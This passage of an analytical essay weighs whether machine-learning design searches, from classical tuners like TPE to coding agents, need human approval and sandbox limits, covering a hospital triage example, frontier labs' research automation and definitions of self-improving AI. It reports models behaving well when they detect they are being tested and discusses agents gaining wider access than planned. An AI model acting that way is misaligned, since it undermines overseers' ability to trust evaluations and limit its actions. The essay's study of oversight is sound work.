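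The 5,000 visits used for the search include about 250 urgent ones. If a design catches 90 percent of urgent patients, chance alone gives its measured rate a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 250), or 1.9 percentage points. Among 300 equally good designs, the one with the highest measured rate could look up to 6.4 points better than it is, on average. A classifier that misses 10 urgent patients in 100 might then appear to miss fewer than 4. As with the image classifiers, mistakes shared across designs would probably make the overestimate smaller, but the hospital still needs fresh data before it relies on the figure.

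With these limits, the agent could do little damage during the search, and the hospital would probably lose little accuracy, since good model types for this kind of data already exist. TPE might do just as well with the same slots. Three problems would remain, whichever searcher the hospital used.

The metric could be wrong. Plain accuracy would be a poor choice because a classifier that never marks anyone as urgent is right 95 percent of the time. The labels can be wrong too. If the records count only admitted patients as urgent, a patient whom staff wrongly sent home is labeled not urgent. The classifier would learn to repeat that mistake, and it would be scored as correct on the hidden test data because they contain the same error.

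The classifier could also do harm once it leaves the sandbox. It might miss heart attacks in a group of patients with few past records, or nurses might stop checking on people it marks as not urgent. Limits on the designer have no effect on these problems, so the hospital would have to test the classifier with staff and patients.

Finally, people can carry information past the barriers. If the last test is disappointing, the team may change the slots, run the search again and reuse the same three months of visits. After five rounds, the best result could be too high by as much as 1.8σ on average, even if nothing has improved. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) relates this kind of bias to how much the choice of result depends on the data. An engineer might also copy the agent's code out of the sandbox to solve another problem, and the code would then run with the engineer's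 access. Once nurses act on the classifier's output, that output will partly shape the new records that the next search trains on.

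## Does competition push developers toward agentic designers?

Even where confining a searcher has few drawbacks, a developer may drop the limits if rivals get results faster without them. Gwern expects this pressure in nearly every field. Gwern thinks people want things done, and advice is only a substitute. A driver, for example, wants directions only as a means of arriving. Companies that let software act should therefore beat companies whose software waits for a person.

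The argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes with several steps. If a person's step takes up a share *h* of the total time, then no improvement to the other steps can speed up the whole process by more than:

$$\frac{1}{h}$$

Gwern gives the example of a trading program whose human overseer causes half of the delay in each decision. Faster software alone can never make the program more than twice as fast as it is now. As the software improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, so removing them brings a larger gain.

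Gwern thinks people who work with a program eventually stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

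Taking people out of the loop is also risky. Gwern mentions the trading firm Knight Capital and explains that the few people left may not understand a fault in time to stop the losses.

### Fifteen minutes per trial

Suppose the developer of the image classifier has eight hours of computing time and each trial takes five minutes. An unattended searcher can run 96 trials. If a person spends 15 minutes approving each design before training, a trial takes 20 minutes and only 24 fit. Even if training took no time, the approvals would limit the search to 32 designs.

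If one design in a hundred is good enough, a random search has a 62 percent chance of finding one in 96 trials and a 21 percent chance in 24. The approvals also take six hours of someone's time. A developer with competitors would not work this way for long.

But a person doesn't have to approve every trial:

| What the person approves | Trials in eight hours |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96 |
| The search space, once at the start | 93 |
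| The final design, once at the end | 93 |
| Batches of twelve designs | 75 |
| Every design | 24 |

A single approval of the search space lowers the chance of success only from 62 to 61 percent. Approval adds proportionally less time when trials are longer. A 15-minute check adds about 2 percent to a twelve-hour training run.

A single approval at the start works well for a closed search space, because a person can read the whole list of options. An agent that edits code has no such list, so the person has to approve its sandbox instead. Checking only the final design would show whether the classifier works, but not what the agent did overnight.

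The bottleneck argument therefore supports requiring fewer approvals, but not granting wider permissions. One can still lead to the other when an agent gets stuck. If the agent needs a missing software package two hours into the run and nobody is awake to install it, the developer loses the other 72 trials. After a few such nights, the developer will be tempted to give the agent internet access.

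People are not always the slowest step, either. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found AI helped researchers less in the laboratory than elsewhere. The hospital that waits three months for new patient records before its last test would save almost no time by skipping a 15-minute review.

### Which decisions have to be fast?

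Drexler accepts that competition will push people to hand over tactical decisions to AI systems when speed matters, as in steering a missile or trading shares. He sees little pressure to hand over strategic decisions, which have higher stakes and are less urgent, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose among. A strategy that people settled on slowly can still include very fast responses. Drexler's example is US nuclear strategy, which provides for an immediate counterstrike but which planners have revised over decades.

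A search for an image classifier contains both kinds:

| Decision | How often it comes up | Does a short delay cost many trials? |
|---|---|---|
| Which design to train next, and whether to stop a bad run | Every few minutes | Yes |
| What the searcher may change and access | Once per search | No |
| Which data and metric to use | Once per project, with occasional revisions | No |
| Whether to put the model into use | Once per model | No |

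Drexler also separates three roles for people in AI research. Participation means acting inside the loop, where a person can slow it down. Guidance means setting objectives and judging results, and monitoring means watching for signs of trouble. Guidance and monitoring can happen outside the loop, so a company can keep people in those roles without falling behind competitors.

Human guidance works only if people can still understand what they are guiding. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 AI researchers producing 1,000 tokens per second each would write about 10¹² tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 10⁸ words a day. These readers would have to rely on other AI systems for summaries, and Lermen expects them to check the summaries less carefully once the first few turn out to be right.

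For a single narrow model, an overnight run like Karpathy's leaves about a hundred lines of results and one changed file, which an engineer can look through in the morning. Large laboratories are much closer to Lermen's case.

A menu of options can also mislead. Drexler warns that when AI systems compete for users, the most popular ones may give advice that is appealing instead of good. He expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority, but a tired manager who always picks the agent's first suggestion has very little control in practice.

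### What developers of narrow models use

Some companies already pay for search tools that use language models to improve ordinary narrow models. Coolblue and Klarna, for example, paid to use AlphaEvolve, in which a language model draws on knowledge from its training to propose changes, but they did not give the model control of the search loop.

Kaggle-style contests reward agents more directly, because only the final ranking counts and nobody has to maintain the winning model. AIRA_2 did well on such tasks, while the researchers who built the ultrasound model still chose TPE. These cases show that narrow-model developers can choose from the whole range of searchers. But vendors and researchers selected these cases for publication, so they are weak evidence of which kind is most common.

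### What the frontier laboratories report

Companies that build the most capable general models have gone much further. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how coding agents affect the company's own research. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

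Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines Infobae's figures with those in a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
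| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

Agents do well at watching a training run, which is a tactical job. They usually failed at building an evaluator, which is much closer to deciding what the search is for. In a design loop, building the evaluator is also the work a developer has most reason to keep away from the system doing the search.

People still supplied most of the important ideas. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every core idea they named for OpenAI's two latest models. Pretraining researchers described a more mixed process for the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher's idea began to work well only after Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, suggested a change. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), described people as still setting priorities and deciding whether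 to scale up, pause or deploy. Drexler predicted a similar division of work.

The researchers value the agents. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, so respondents may have exaggerated how much they would give up. But an organization whose staff value agents this much will find it hard to stop using them while its rivals continue.

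#### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded from internal data and interviews that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the current speedup to AI. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI contributed mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

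The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that staff using the most capable internal model considered themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive. Amdahl's law is one way to reconcile a twelvefold gain in people's work with a doubling of overall progress. The whole process would be twice as fast if 55 percent of the original time went to work that became 12 times faster and the rest did not change. This is only an illustration, because METR found the self-reports hard to interpret and the two figures measure different things. METR also saw no clear bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

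Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

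Google DeepMind's October safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant overall speedup. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes that people delegated entirely to agents rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September. The rest still needed a person's input, and people also chose research directions, planned experiments and diagnosed training problems.

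The company's leaders have been more enthusiastic. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) summarized an interview on November 30 in which Koray Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for faster model releases but called human oversight essential. He spoke about six weeks after the safety report, so the situation may have changed in between. The report at least gives figures that others can compare over time.

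Competition probably explains part of this automation. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules while the company described how it was speeding up its research. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for an industry-wide slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. A company that wants everyone to slow down but keeps accelerating may believe it would fall behind if it stopped alone, though it may also simply find the agents useful.

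### Why the pressure differs between the two markets

A better general model can help to build the next one, whereas a better image classifier cannot. Lermen describes the feedback in frontier research with a simple equation, in which *C* is the ability of an automated researcher and *k* is a constant:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = kC$$

A more capable researcher improves faster, so small advantages compound. Suppose two laboratories start with equal ability. One doubles its ability every year, and the other has a growth rate *k* that is 20 percent larger. After three years, the first has improved by a factor of 8 and the second by a factor of 12, a lead of about 50 percent. Lermen acknowledges that the model assumes no delays from slow experiments, limited data or scarce hardware.

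Nothing similar happens to a company that classifies pictures. If its searcher finds good designs 20 percent sooner, the company finishes 20 percent sooner, but the new classifier does not help with the next search. Its rivals can also rent the same language model. The automation of frontier research is therefore weak evidence about what building a narrow model requires, even though developers of narrow models may later rent the general models that frontier research produces.

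The incentive to use a better design tool also depends on the company's size. Suppose a design agent improves a classifier's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and each mistake costs $10. The improvement is worth $200 a year to a company that classifies 10,000 pictures a year, and $2 million a year to one that classifies 100 million. Only the larger company has much reason to pay for the best design tool available.

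The smaller company may still use an agent to avoid hiring an engineer. An agent can load the data, write the training script and explain the result to someone who has never trained a model. This saving could be the stronger pressure in the narrow market. But the agent doesn't have to run the search itself to provide the saving, since it can write a script that calls TPE and then stop.

### Reasons to use something simpler

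Agents can be expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day in October at the company's list prices, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own agents, and an image classifier needs far less work than a frontier model. Still, a developer who uses TPE avoids the expense of agents.

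Hybrids such as Centaur offer a compromise, since a developer can get their performance without giving an agent a command line.

Repeating a search is also easier with a classical tuner, which will largely retrace its steps if given the same code, data and random seed. A company that rents a language model depends on the supplier to keep the same version available, and Google has already changed AlphaEvolve's default model more than once. Losing access to a version is a problem for anyone who has to explain later how a design came about. It matters less for the design itself, because the developer can keep the final code and use it to train the model again without the agent.

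Legal responsibility should also slow adoption in some fields. Drexler notes that laws and institutional rules already require human oversight in much of biomedical research, where he considers it part of the task. The hospital in the triage example would be held responsible for a classifier that missed heart attacks, and probably also for an agent that leaked patient records. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some areas, but thinks the competitive pressure to adopt them will remain. A small company that faces neither a regulator nor a large lawsuit will have little legal reason to resist that pressure.

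### The case for keeping researchers involved

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, dispute the idea that removing people is the fastest route even in frontier research. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), they propose "co-improvement", in which developers build AI to do research with people, from choosing problems to analyzing errors.

Advocates of human-AI collaboration argue that people and AI currently have different strengths, so a team should do better than either alone. Researchers reached past breakthroughs, such as the combination of the ImageNet dataset with a new kind of image network, only after trying many approaches that failed. An AI that makes researchers better at this work should bring the next breakthrough sooner. People involved at each step can also correct the direction, whereas an autonomous system might pursue a badly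 specified goal.

Weston and Foerster want developers to train directly for skills such as planning an experiment with a colleague. They expect these skills to improve as coding ability did after companies built tests and training data for it.

The claim about safety is easier to accept than the claim about speed, for which they offer reasons but no experiment. The OpenAI researcher whose idea needed a change from Codex is an example of what they hope for. But they also expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas, and a human-AI team's advantage lasts only as long as both contribute. In chess, the human partner's contribution largely disappeared within about ten years.

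Lermen is less hopeful, partly because automation favors whatever is easy to score. The best published result on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to more than 85 percent in early 2026. Each correct fix gives a clear signal that an automated researcher can optimize. No comparable score exists for whether a model is honest or will accept correction. A model may also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Lermen cites measurements of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in which probes of its internal activity detected signs of this recognition in 29 percent of transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1 percent.

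If Lermen is right, competition will speed up capability research more than the safety research meant to keep it under control, though some safety research would speed up too. Lermen mentions a benchmark for one method of interpreting networks and an Anthropic project in which automated agents worked on a supervision problem. People can also turn some safety requirements into scores. The hospital, for example, could measure how many urgent patients a classifier misses in each age group.

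A narrow design loop has a milder version of the same imbalance. Accuracy is easy to measure, while the side effects of a search are not, so a company that compares searchers by accuracy alone will tend to choose the one with the most freedom if that freedom improves accuracy even slightly.

### Would a ban on self-improving AI cover ordinary tuning?

A law could remove some of the competitive pressure by binding every company at once. In September 2026, US congressman Ro Khanna announced a bill to ban self-improving AI, according to the Russian article on Google DeepMind's report. The effect of such a law on ordinary tuning would depend on how it defines self-improvement, a term people already use in very different ways.

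The Indian Express describes recursive self-improvement as the ability to "fully autonomously design and develop its own successor without any human intervention". Weston and Foerster define it in a table as a system that "designs successively more capable versions of itself". Mint describes an approach that "enables AI systems to assist in the development of future AI models". None of these is a legal definition, but applying them to four cases shows how much the wording matters:

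| Case | The Indian Express | Weston and Foerster | Mint |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPE tunes an image classifier | No | No | Yes, if TPE counts as AI |
| AlphaEvolve speeds up Gemini's training | No, because people ran the project | Doubtful, because Gemini trained faster but was not redesigned | Yes |
| A research agent rewrites the code that controls another research agent | Probably not, because people set the tasks | Arguably, although the language model stays the same | Yes |
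| A model designs and trains its successor alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Indian Express's wording is so narrow that a company might fall outside it by having one person approve the final step, while Mint's is broad enough to cover much of the machine-learning industry. Weston and Foerster come closest to separating ordinary tuning from the research that worries Lermen. Their table puts architecture search and AlphaEvolve in a separate category, in which a system changes its structure, code or learning algorithm. Recursive self-improvement requires a system to improve its weights, training data, objective, architecture and code.

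A lawmaker who wanted to leave ordinary tuning unregulated could ask whether the model a design tool produces can itself design models. An image classifier can't design another classifier, whichever tool found it, but a new language model may well be a better research agent than the one that helped build it.

A ban on superintelligence would work differently, since it would depend on what a system can do rather than how developers made it. TPE and the image classifier would be far below the limit. The ban could still affect narrow-model developers indirectly, by limiting how capable a proposer they could rent.
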